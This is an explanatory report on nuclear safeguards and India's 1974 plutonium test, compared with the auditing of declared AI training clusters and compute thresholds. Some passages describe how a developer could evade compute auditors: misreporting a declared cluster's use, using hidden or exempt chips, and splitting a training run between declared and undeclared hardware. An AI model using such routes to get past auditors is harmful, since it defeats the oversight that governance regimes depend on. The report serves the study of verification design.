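# Safeguards, India's 1974 Plutonium and the Auditing of Declared AI Training Clusters

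## Plutonium, safeguards and AI computing: the basic concepts

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and record checks an outside body uses to try to verify that nuclear material or equipment is not being used for a forbidden purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out most of them. Its inspectors may enter only the places that an agreement opens to them, but the governments that read their findings usually want to know what can be concluded about the whole country.

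India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, while IAEA inspectors were working at other Indian sites. A similar problem has since arisen in AI governance. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and researchers have asked whether auditors could check what these chips do, much as inspectors check reactors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the comparison at length and divides the nuclear inspector's work into checking the facilities a state has declared and finding out whether it has others. An auditor of AI data centres would have the same two tasks.

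### How a reactor makes plutonium

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it from uranium, which comes out of the ground as a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. By the figures in the *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022), natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238. When a slow neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits, giving off heat and two or three fresh neutrons. One of these has to split another uranium-235 nucleus if the chain reaction is to continue. Some of the rest enter nuclei of uranium-238 and stay there, and that starts the following sequence:

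uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

At each of the last two steps, one of the neutrons in the nucleus becomes a proton and the nucleus emits a beta particle (an electron). The extra proton makes the atom a different element. Most of the change happens within days, and it occurs in any reactor whose fuel contains uranium-238, whatever the reactor's purpose. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so anyone who knows the reactor's power record can estimate how much plutonium its fuel has produced.

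Heavy water lets a country fuel a reactor with natural uranium and so avoid enrichment, the difficult industrial process of raising the share of uranium-235. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, and fast neutrons are poor at splitting uranium-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons through collisions. Ordinary water slows them well, but its hydrogen absorbs too many for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. In heavy water, deuterium (hydrogen with one extra neutron) replaces ordinary hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons. Heavy water is not nuclear material, but a safeguards agreement can still list it as an item to be monitored.

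Spent reactor fuel cannot be used directly in a bomb because plutonium makes up only a small fraction of it, mixed with leftover uranium and with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei. In reprocessing, operators working behind heavy shielding dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. This works because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Enrichment cannot use this method because it has to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

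The IAEA's planning figures show how much reprocessing matters. The agency estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in used fuel into finished metal parts for a bomb, one to three weeks if it started with pure plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days if it started with plutonium metal. These times assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the state has practised the process. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make an explosive device. The figure allows for losses in processing, so a single device may contain less.

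The plutonium route thus runs through two installations, a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and a safeguards agreement may cover one without the other.

### Item-specific and comprehensive safeguards

The IAEA defines safeguards as the technical means by which it verifies whether states are meeting the commitments in their safeguards agreements. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, because the IAEA has no authority to inspect a plant that the state has made no commitment about.

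The physical work is considerable. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency in 2025 made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, kept up nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. Much of this supports a form of bookkeeping. The operator divides a plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one over a set period:

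material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The additions include receipts and any new production, and the removals include shipments and known losses. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the amount unaccounted for is seldom exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore compare this amount with the expected measurement error, and an amount well beyond that error needs an explanation. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals.

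The scope of safeguards differs from country to country. An item-specific agreement names particular facilities, equipment or material, such as a reactor, its fuel or a stock of heavy water, and forbids their military use. Items are often listed because a supplier made safeguards a condition of sale, but a state may also volunteer an installation of its own. Since 1975 these agreements have also explicitly forbidden the use of listed items for any nuclear explosive device. Inspectors are there to detect the diversion of listed material or the misuse of listed items, and they do not cover the rest of the country's nuclear programme.

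A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, and the state must declare that material to the IAEA. States without nuclear weapons accept this arrangement when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under such an agreement, the IAEA also aims to detect undeclared material and activities anywhere in the state, and it has the right to apply safeguards to material the state has failed to declare.

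Under an item-specific agreement, a state may, if the IAEA agrees, remove material from safeguards by substituting comparable material from its unsafeguarded stock. Substitution makes no sense under a comprehensive agreement, because the state should have no unsafeguarded peaceful stock to draw on.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it contains is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares one reactor and a store with 400 fuel rods. Inspectors count 400 rods, measure a sample, find every seal intact and calculate a material balance that shows nothing missing. Everything they checked was declared accurately, but the declaration is incomplete because the country has a second, undeclared reactor forty kilometres away.

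Inspectors who count the rods at the store weekly instead of yearly will be more certain of the 400, but no closer to finding the second reactor unless it takes its fuel from that store. If it does, the count will come up short or someone will have to falsify it. A hidden site that draws on a declared one can therefore leave a trace in the declared site's records, but a hidden site with its own supply of uranium need not.

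Completeness also depends on what the state had to declare. The IAEA uses "undeclared" only for material and activities that a state was required to report and did not. Under a comprehensive agreement, the second reactor in the example is undeclared and the country is in breach. If the country instead has an item-specific agreement that names only the first reactor, it breaks no safeguards rule by not reporting the second. The second reactor is then unsafeguarded, meaning that no inspection agreement covers it, though it may be well known to neighbouring countries.

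The IAEA words its yearly findings accordingly. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and reached the conclusions below. The Additional Protocol, mentioned in the first two rows, is a later agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

| Legal basis | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
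| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement alone | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Item-specific agreements (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offers by the five nuclear-weapon states of the treaty | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
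| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for states holding little material | 15 | No conclusion |

Only the first row is a conclusion about a whole country. For 92 other states with comprehensive agreements, the agency vouched only for what they had declared. The results for 2025 were almost the same. In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU counted 75 states with the full conclusion and 63 whose evaluation was still under way. The finding for India covers only the listed items, and would be the same whether the rest of India's nuclear programme were entirely civil or entirely military.

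### Training runs, clusters and thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the computation that produces these numbers or substantially changes them. Developers carry out large runs on a cluster, a group of AI chips joined by fast connections to work on one job. Once a model is finished, the same cluster can run it for customers. From outside the building, it is hard to tell whether the chips are running a finished model or training a new one.

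The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. The number follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak is included because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In large training runs it is commonly between 30% and 50%. Chips also differ greatly in speed, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent is about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number is stored in 16 binary digits. A chip two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 4,000 of them equal 10,000 H100s. The unit ignores differences in memory and networking, which can matter a good deal.

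Take 10,000 H100-equivalents that run for 90 days at 40% of peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the product is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets its threshold at 10^26. By the formula above, training with 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, 16,000 for half a year or 8,000 for a full year. A FLOP threshold therefore sets a product of chips and time rather than a minimum number of chips. A developer can reach it with a smaller cluster by training for longer, although a single H100 would need close to 8,000 years.

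Safeguards have a counterpart to this, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion: the removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over time. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium that a given bomb design needs, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. Baker noted that a computing threshold would have to move with it to keep covering the same risks. Even a perfect count of operations shows only whether a run crossed the threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that judging whether the threshold is in the right place needs a separate analysis.

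### Hidden, uncovered and misused sites

An inspectorate can miss a forbidden activity because the site is hidden, because the site is known but the rules don't cover it, or because the operator misuses a site under inspection. This report treats these cases separately because evidence that would expose one may be useless for detecting another.

A hidden site is one the inspectors do not know exists. The second reactor in the example above is hidden if nobody has noticed it. In computing, the equivalent is hidden capacity, meaning chips unknown to the auditor that could together carry out a training run above the threshold. The chips need not be in one building, and Baker and colleagues set out to cover both concealed data centres and large, scattered collections of chips. Measurements inside declared sites give only indirect evidence of hidden capacity, such as chips missing from a declared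 hall. Without such evidence, hidden capacity has to be found by searching outside the declared sites.

A site can be known to exist and still fall outside the rules. Foreign governments may have photographs of it and a fair idea of its output, but inspectors have no right to enter. The Trombay reprocessing plant was such a site, since other governments knew of it before the 1974 test and India had no duty to declare it. An AI equivalent might be a military data centre that an agreement exempts, or one in a country that never signed. Better cameras and statistics would not help an auditor there, because the auditor would have no legal right of access.

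Misuse takes place at a site that is already under inspection. The IAEA's example is a safeguarded reactor whose operator adds extra uranium, leaves it there long enough to form plutonium and removes it without telling anyone. A declared cluster is a group of chips whose existence and use an auditor has on record. Its operator could likewise report that the chips were serving customers while using them to train a model. The quality of inspection matters a great deal in such cases, because the inspectors are already in the right place.

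Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI in a similar way. They separate testing whether declared uses comply from testing for undeclared uses, which they divide into those at known data centres and those at hidden ones. Their scheme seems to assume a rule that covers every large data centre, since it has no separate category for known sites outside the rule, the category that matters most for the Indian case.

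A single programme can pass through more than one of these situations. In one IAEA example, a state diverts used fuel from a declared stock, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the plutonium to metal at a location unknown to the agency. A developer could similarly split a training run, doing most of the work on a declared cluster under a false description and finishing the model on chips unknown to any auditor.

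## The 1974 plutonium: facilities, agreements and quantities

CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay, was a 40-megawatt research reactor. The United States provided its heavy water, hence the "US" in its name. American officials at first had to infer that the plutonium in the 1974 device came from CIRUS. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable sent on the day of the test, treated this as an assumption. Later accounts state it as fact, including *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011), a collection of declassified American papers.

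India's other research reactors were too small to have produced the 1974 plutonium. Apsara, at one megawatt, could have made at most a third of a kilogram of plutonium a year, and Zerlina ran at only 100 watts. The power stations at Tarapur and Rajasthan were large enough, but both were under IAEA safeguards.

### From fuel rods to the explosion

CIRUS burned both Canadian and Indian uranium. Canada agreed to send up to 100 fuel elements, and Indian engineers made others at Trombay, where a uranium metal plant had opened in 1959. The reactor sustained its first chain reaction in July 1960. It began making weapons-grade plutonium that year, according to the chronology of the Wisconsin Project, an American group that follows the trade in nuclear technology. Operators get weapons-grade plutonium by removing the fuel early, because plutonium that stays in a reactor absorbs more neutrons and turns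 into heavier isotopes, which make a bomb harder to design.

The used rods went to the reprocessing plant on the same site. AERB, India's nuclear regulator, says the plant entered service in 1964, while BARC's *Reprocessing and Waste Management* (2022), a newsletter from the research centre at Trombay, gives 1965. The plant may have started operating in 1964 and formally opened in 1965. It seems to have stopped in 1972 for decontamination, repairs and expansion, so its operators had probably separated the plutonium for the device by then.

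Public evidence is thinnest on how Indian scientists then turned the separated plutonium into metal and shaped it. Abraham and Ramana, scholars of the Indian programme who wrote on the test's fiftieth anniversary, recount that its planners avoided putting decisions on paper, a practice that Raja Ramanna, who led the design, described in a documentary film. The historian George Perkovich, quoted by the National Security Archive, conjectured that concentrated work on the main components began in spring 1972 and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved final preparations that September.

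The device exploded underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, at 8.05 am on 18 May 1974. Estimates of its yield range from 8 to 12 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT).

### The contracts for CIRUS

Canada gave the reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development scheme. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement of 28 April 1956, India provided the site and local labour and materials. Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture, supervised the installation and trained the staff. An information sheet from the construction period, now at Learning on Screen, put the total cost at £5.3 million and Canada's share at £2.75 million.

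In return, India promised to use "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" for peaceful purposes only. Those words cover all the plutonium CIRUS would make, whoever supplied the fuel. On the fuel supply, the two governments agreed only to settle it before the reactor was ready to run.

The American contract was similar. In minutes approved in June 1956, the US Atomic Energy Commission (1956) required India to use the heavy water in its research reactor programme and keep it within the country. The Commission had already authorised 10 short tons and now added 11 more, which cost about $616,000 at $28 a pound. Schneider later recalled that India also agreed to use the heavy water for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes".

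Neither contract could have assigned inspection to the IAEA, which did not exist until 1957 and had no rules for inspectors in effect until June 1961. But the suppliers could have inspected CIRUS themselves, and Canada had a second chance to insist on this when it negotiated the fuel supply.

That negotiation produced a letter of 6 February 1960 from the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi to Prime Minister Nehru. Harry Williamson, a Canadian diplomat, showed it to American officials that April but would not let them keep a copy, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records its contents. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but it would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel elements, and the two countries would have to write the report together.

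According to the letter, this last provision could not work, because Canadian and Indian rods would sit in the same reactor and nobody could tell afterwards which plutonium had come from which. Instead, India could choose to place an equivalent quantity at Canada's disposal at a fair market price, and Canada received first refusal on any plutonium India did not want to keep. Canada therefore had a promise covering everything the reactor produced, but its means of checking applied only to a part that nobody could identify.

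The American official who read the letter told Williamson he thought the Canadians "had no safeguards". Williamson privately agreed that the terms were poor. Lorne Gray of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state reactor company, had negotiated the original arrangement directly with Homi Bhabha, the head of India's programme. Canada's foreign ministry learned of it only afterwards.

Three days later Williamson argued that Canada could not introduce safeguards in a supplement because the 1956 agreement contained none. The American replied that his own government tried to add missing safeguards whenever it amended an agreement or sold fuel under one. Williamson also said that without a deal India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel, and that Canada feared the reactor would then fail and damage Canadian prestige. By 1960 Canada had built most of what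 India needed, and a threat to withdraw would have hurt Canada too.

### Stricter terms for the power stations

Canada intended to seek stricter safeguards on later sales to India. A diplomatic telegram summarised in *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) reports that Canadian diplomats told the French foreign ministry that Canada would demand adequate bilateral safeguards on any power station its firms sold to India, and that it wanted every potential supplier to do the same. France was an obvious country to approach because it had reactors to sell and did not always require inspections. Sarkar (2013), in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, found that India turned down a French offer of unsafeguarded reactors for its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, and chose partly safeguarded American ones because they came with a favourable loan from the US Export-Import Bank.

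Bhabha had suggested that the Americans use wording like that of the Canadian letter, but they refused. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) contains the terms they obtained instead in the Tarapur agreement of 1963. India recorded an objection in that agreement. It would accept safeguards on the reactors and other equipment only because Tarapur would burn nothing but American uranium and the plutonium made from it, so inspecting the fuel entailed inspecting the equipment. The United States did not share this view. On India's principle, a foreign-supplied reactor that burned Indian uranium would not be subject to safeguards, and CIRUS burned a good deal of Indian uranium.

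The two sides reached a different compromise for Rajasthan, in which Canada accepted the same inspections at its own Douglas Point station in Ontario. This removed the complaint that only the buyer had to accept inspections. The agreement covers all nuclear material that either station uses or produces, including Indian-made fuel. India continued to resist wider commitments. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* recounts that in 1976 India accepted an expensive delay to the second Rajasthan reactor to avoid giving Canada peaceful-use promises about other Indian facilities.

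### What inspectors could visit in May 1974

The position on the day of the test was as follows.

| Facility | Supplier | Governing agreement | Who could inspect | Express ban on explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS reactor, Trombay | Canada; heavy water from the United States | Canada–India agreement of 1956 and letter of 1960; American heavy-water contract | India itself; Canada jointly with India, on request | None; peaceful purposes only |
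| Trombay reprocessing plant | India, with some reported foreign design help | None | No outside body | None |
| Tarapur power station | United States (General Electric) | US–India agreement of 1963; IAEA agreement of January 1971 | IAEA | On "atomic weapons" and military uses; peaceful explosives not mentioned |
| Rajasthan power station | Canada | Canada–India agreement of 1963; IAEA agreement of September 1971 | IAEA | None; peaceful purposes only |

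The original texts show how thorough the IAEA's work at the two power stations could be. At Tarapur, the agency's initial list included two reactors and 598 fuel elements, with the uranium weighed to the nearest gram. Plutonium came under the agreement as soon as the reactors produced it. Before moving listed material to a new building, India had to notify the agency and let it review the design. India could reprocess Tarapur fuel domestically only if India and the United States agreed that safeguards would work there. Inspectors could also ask to see other places, documents and people relevant to the use of what the United States had supplied.

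The Rajasthan inventory, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974), is just as exact. It lists 3,418 fuel bundles, two of which, according to a note, had gone to the research centre at Trombay. The agency therefore had a record of about 27 kilograms of natural uranium at Trombay, but no right to enter the reprocessing plant there.

It would have gained that right if India had sent Tarapur or Rajasthan fuel to the plant, because both agreements applied inspection wherever the material went. India did not need to do this, since CIRUS could use uranium from the metal plant at Trombay and sent its used fuel to a plant on the same site. None of this material passed through the inspected power stations, so their accounts could balance without including it.

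The last column of the table shows a separate weakness. If India had taken the plutonium from Rajasthan instead, inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing it was missing. But the Rajasthan agreement predated the explicit ban of 1975 and did not expressly forbid a peaceful explosion.

### How much plutonium CIRUS made

CIRUS's operating records remain secret, as the memoir *Inaccessible archive* (2022) explains, so outsiders have to estimate its output from its power. At full power all year, a 40-megawatt reactor produces

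40 MW × 365 days = 14,600 megawatt-days of heat

At about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, that makes 13.1 kilograms a year. No research reactor runs without a break. If CIRUS achieved between 50% and 80% of its maximum, its annual output was

13.1 kg × 0.5 to 0.8 ≈ 6.6 to 10.5 kg

Published estimates put the plutonium in the 1974 device at up to 8 kilograms, or between nine and fifteen months of production at these rates. PURNIMA, a small experimental reactor at Trombay, used 21.8 kilograms of plutonium fuel. If that figure refers to plutonium oxide, the usual form for reactor fuel, it included about 19 kilograms of plutonium. Even if all 21.8 kilograms was plutonium, the device and PURNIMA together needed just under 30 kilograms, or roughly three to four and a half years of CIRUS output. CIRUS had been running for nearly fourteen years by May 1974.

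Over that whole period the formula gives 91 to 146 kilograms. A Canadian estimate was lower, at 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium from the Trombay reactor, according to a cable sent from the American embassy in Ottawa two weeks after the test (State Department, 1974). The official who made the estimate thought the true figure was close to the upper limit, or even considerably above it. CIRUS would have averaged about 55% of its maximum output to produce 100 kilograms, and 27% to produce 50 kilograms. Low power in the early years could explain some of the gap between the formula and the Canadian estimate, as could fuel left in the reactor too long to yield weapons-grade material.

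No one could have detected the diversion of plutonium to a bomb from these figures. The range from 91 to 146 kilograms spans 55 kilograms, nearly seven times the largest estimate of the plutonium in the device. An outsider who knew only the reactor's rated power and guessed its working hours could calculate that India had enough for a bomb, but could not have noticed 8 kilograms going missing. Detecting that loss would have required weighing and sampling inside the reprocessing plant, where no outside body had access.

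According to the same cable, however, officials of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board who had repeatedly inspected the Canadian-assisted sites in India privately believed that Rajasthan had also added to India's weapons-grade stock. They knew of at least "several" fuel bundles that had left the reactor after giving off well under 600 megawatt-days of heat per tonne of uranium. Plutonium from such lightly used fuel suits weapons, and a power station gains nothing by removing its fuel so soon. Operators can also refuel reactors of the Rajasthan type while they run, which makes it harder for inspectors to confirm how long each bundle stayed inside.

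The quantities were probably tiny. The inventory figures give about 13.3 kilograms of uranium per bundle, so even at the full 600 megawatt-days per tonne, one bundle would hold about 7 grams of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium would take about 1,100 bundles. The timing also makes Rajasthan a less likely source for the device, since the station began operating in 1973 and the Trombay plant appears to have shut down in 1972. Operators remove faulty fuel early, which would explain a few such bundles equally well.

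### Who designed the reprocessing plant

Indian official accounts describe the plant as part of a national achievement. BARC describes it as the start of the country's work on reprocessing. AERB adds that BARC used its experience there to build a larger plant at Tarapur in the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *India's Atomic Energy Programme* presents the entire fuel cycle, from uranium exploration to reprocessing, as the result of deliberately choosing self-reliance over "softer options". These accounts show that Indian scientists ran the plant and learned from it, but do not establish who originally designed it.

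Abraham and Ramana doubt the broader claim and argue that the programme advertised its self-reliance while depending heavily on foreign technology. For plutonium production before 1974, they are plainly right about the reactor and its first heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's chronology adds a German-built heavy-water plant at Nangal, which opened in 1962.

The reprocessing plant is harder to classify as indigenous. India owned and operated it, but the design may not have been entirely Indian. Some histories credit Vitro International, an American engineering firm, with early design work, though these reports are second-hand and it is unclear how much of the finished plant that work would account for. The firm's involvement would not change the legal position, because safeguards came to India as conditions of specific sales. An outline design supplied without conditions would have given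 no foreign government a right to inspect the plant.

### Whether an explosion could be peaceful

All India Radio announced the test as an underground nuclear explosion "for peaceful purposes". The wording mattered legally because India's promises to Canada and the United States ruled out any other kind of explosion. *Dateline New Delhi* (Foreign Policy, 1986) attributes India's insistence on the wording to those promises.

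India's argument started from the civil uses of nuclear explosives, which engineers in several countries took seriously. American and Soviet weapons laboratories had promoted the idea. In November 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament that nuclear devices might be used to build large tunnels and clear away mountains. According to the National Security Archive, India later insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives. In February 1972 American analysts foresaw that India would defend a test as consistent with its agreements.

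The wording of other treaties gave this position some support. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had refused to join, forbids its non-nuclear members to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". This suggests that its drafters did not expect a ban on weapons alone to cover all nuclear explosives. The Tarapur agreement, which the United States had signed in 1963, defined an atomic weapon by its "principal purpose", so a device made for excavation would arguably have fallen outside the definition. Although the Tarapur agreement did not govern CIRUS, its wording made it harder for Washington to argue that everyone had always understood "peaceful" to exclude explosives.

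The US government replied in 1970 that nobody could distinguish the technology of a peaceful explosive from that of a weapon, so using the plutonium in any explosive device would break the guarantee of peaceful use. The National Security Archive dates such a warning to October 1970. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) refers to an aide-memoire, a written summary of a diplomatic position, dated 16 November 1970, which named CIRUS and the American heavy water. These may have been two communications or one with conflicting dates. Either way, India had the American interpretation in writing more than three years before the test. Schneider's cable notes that India did not accept it.

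Around the autumn of 1970, Canadian officials stopped receiving statistics on India's plutonium production. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium for "any kind of nuclear device". Mazer (2016) concluded in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology* that the 1974 test had exposed "the inadequacy of moral suasion".

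The suppliers had the stronger technical argument, since a nuclear explosive built for excavation can also serve as a weapon. Their legal case was weaker because they had accepted the word "peaceful" in 1956 without a definition that settled the question, and a warning in 1970 could not change a contract that India read differently. After that warning, though, India could not claim to have misunderstood the American position.

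American officials also did not know whether American heavy water had been in CIRUS when the reactor made the plutonium for the device, because India had been producing its own heavy water at Nangal since 1962. In August 1974 the staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission recommended that the government ask India, but only after obtaining assurances about Tarapur.

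## What foreign governments knew before the test

The 1974 test surprised foreign governments, although they had known about the Trombay reprocessing plant for ten years and had a fair idea of how much plutonium it could separate. They knew far less about whether Indira Gandhi had decided to explode a device. Readers can trace each subject separately in declassified American papers, which also record much of what Canadian officials thought.

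### The plant and its plutonium

India announced the plant publicly, and in April 1964 the American consul in Bombay sent Washington a press release from India's Department of Atomic Energy on its start-up, purpose and safety. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) lists both the consul's dispatch and a CIA study from that November. The CIA's analysts reported that India was also building a plant to make plutonium metal, which a bomb requires, and could have it working by autumn 1965 if it chose to.

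In May 1964 the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) reported that operators of India's CIRUS reactor were changing its fuel every six months. INR thought this quite short for normal research but ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. According to the Wilson Center, the bureau concluded that India had deliberately taken the first of several steps towards a bomb, which was to have unsafeguarded weapons-grade plutonium, or at least the capacity to make it, available on demand. INR had no evidence of a programme to develop a weapon and, in a passage that NDTV quotes, said it would expect to see some if one existed. That assumption was risky, because a small team can do much of the design work with little visible from outside.

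On 19 February 1966 an American KH-7 GAMBIT reconnaissance satellite photographed Trombay. Analysts could use the picture to confirm where the reactor and the plant stood, but not to determine how much plutonium left the plant or where it went. The following month the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report any sign of covert nuclear facilities, or of activity in remote areas that might be the start of a test site.

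Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS in June 1968 and were worried by what they found. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), they told American diplomats that fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium would be weapons-grade, and that India could make up to 12 kilograms a year. CIRUS would have had to run at more than 90% of its maximum output to make that much, so the figure was an upper limit. The inspectors had found that India was producing plutonium suitable for a bomb, but they had no evidence that anyone was using it to make one.

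The Americans had to be careful with this information. In the State Department's *GOI Nuclear Program* (1968), the embassy in New Delhi passed on the Canadian diplomat Eric Wang's harmless account of a visit to the Rajasthan power station. The inspectors were satisfied with the building work, although it was well behind schedule. A week later Washington used that account as a reason to ask Canada about the inspection. Its telegram, the State Department's *Indian Nuclear Program* (1968), told the embassy in Ottawa not to mention other conversations with Wang, which probably included the news about CIRUS.

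Another possible clue came to light only after the test, when a senior official of Canada's state reactor company recalled overhearing a researcher and someone from the Indian defence ministry discuss how well fine gold wire conducts electricity. The conversation apparently took place in 1968, in an electronics laboratory at Trombay. The detonators in an implosion bomb can use such wire, but so can much ordinary electronics, and the official seems to have seen the conversation's significance only in hindsight. A State Department cable sent from Ottawa in June 1974 records the story and adds that Canada had neither held nor planned a full inquiry into what its experts had seen.

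Around autumn 1970 India stopped sending Canada its plutonium statistics, which led to Trudeau's warning. Staff of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board described this "blackout" to American diplomats about 18 months later, according to US Embassy Canada's *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1972). The blackout was a weak reason for suspicion, because India objected to foreign supervision on principle and might have withheld the figures whatever it was doing with the plutonium.

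### The decision to test

Late in 1971, secret sources began telling American intelligence that India was about to test. INR reviewed the reports in January 1972 and noted that India could explode a device underground, for example in an abandoned mine. It also noted that the United States had given only a "relatively modest priority" to collecting the relevant intelligence. INR warned that a determined effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed".

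Canadian officials were more confident. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Intentions* (1972) records that in March a diplomat at the Canadian embassy in Washington reported his government's view that India was keeping its options open and that it would be "impossible" to prepare a test without giving some sign. Both forecasts were partly right. Signs did appear, but nobody who could have pursued them did so in time.

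Canadian experts disagreed about how soon India could be ready to test. Lorne Gray, who had negotiated the CIRUS deal, had just returned from India. He thought there was "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and Homi Sethna, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, remained in office, and he believed a device would take three or four years to prepare. Control Board staff, working from estimates of India's plutonium, thought it would take a year at most. The American science attaché in Ottawa suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. Gray had relied heavily on what Indian officials told him, and they had good reason to keep their plans quiet.

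The main American assessment came in August 1972. *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a briefing for an interagency committee, includes its full text as an attachment. Its drafters put the chances at "roughly even" that India would conduct a test "in the next several years". Later summaries, including one by the National Security Archive, present this as the probability that India had already decided to test, but the drafters gave no odds on that and admitted they did not know how much preliminary work India had done. They expected tight security and few people involved, and were unsure whether intelligence would give precise warning.

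They were much more definite about the plutonium. They wrote that India had enough for 10 to 12 bombs, each similar to the first American device of July 1945, and could add about two a year. That device contained roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the estimate implied a stock of 60 to 72 kilograms. This is within the 50 to 100 kilograms that a Canadian official gave after the test.

A legal annex in the same file identified the likely source of the plutonium about twenty months before the explosion. Tarapur and Rajasthan were under inspection, so its drafters reasoned that any plutonium India took from an American-assisted reactor would probably come from CIRUS, which had a peaceful-use guarantee but no inspectors. Inspection at the power stations thus helped analysts indirectly, because it gave India a reason to get its plutonium elsewhere and India had few other sources.

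Two further clues pointed to a test. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the State Department that India had decided to go ahead and would use the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but American officials discounted the report because it did not represent his ministry's official view. In spring 1973 John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific representative in India, grew suspicious when Raja Ramanna kept him out of the Trombay research centre, even though India had approved his experiment there. The American consul in Bombay reported Pinajian's view that India "may well have decided" to test, but called it impressionistic. Pinajian got some access a month later and noticed that the staff responsible for experiments were absent.

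The following January, four months before India's test, the embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years, mainly because of the country's economic troubles. It acknowledged that it knew little about the debate inside the Indian government.

### The American post-mortem

In July 1974 the staff who coordinated the American intelligence agencies completed a review of the failure. Censors have removed much of the text, but the National Security Archive's account gives the main criticisms. Reporting on India had fallen off in the 20 months before the test. Analysts had concentrated too much on what India could do and too little on what it intended. Some assumed that the "other guy" had the main job of finding hard evidence. The reviewers also criticised the August 1972 estimate for "waffling judgments" and thought the available evidence had justified odds of 60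 to 40 in favour of a decision to test.

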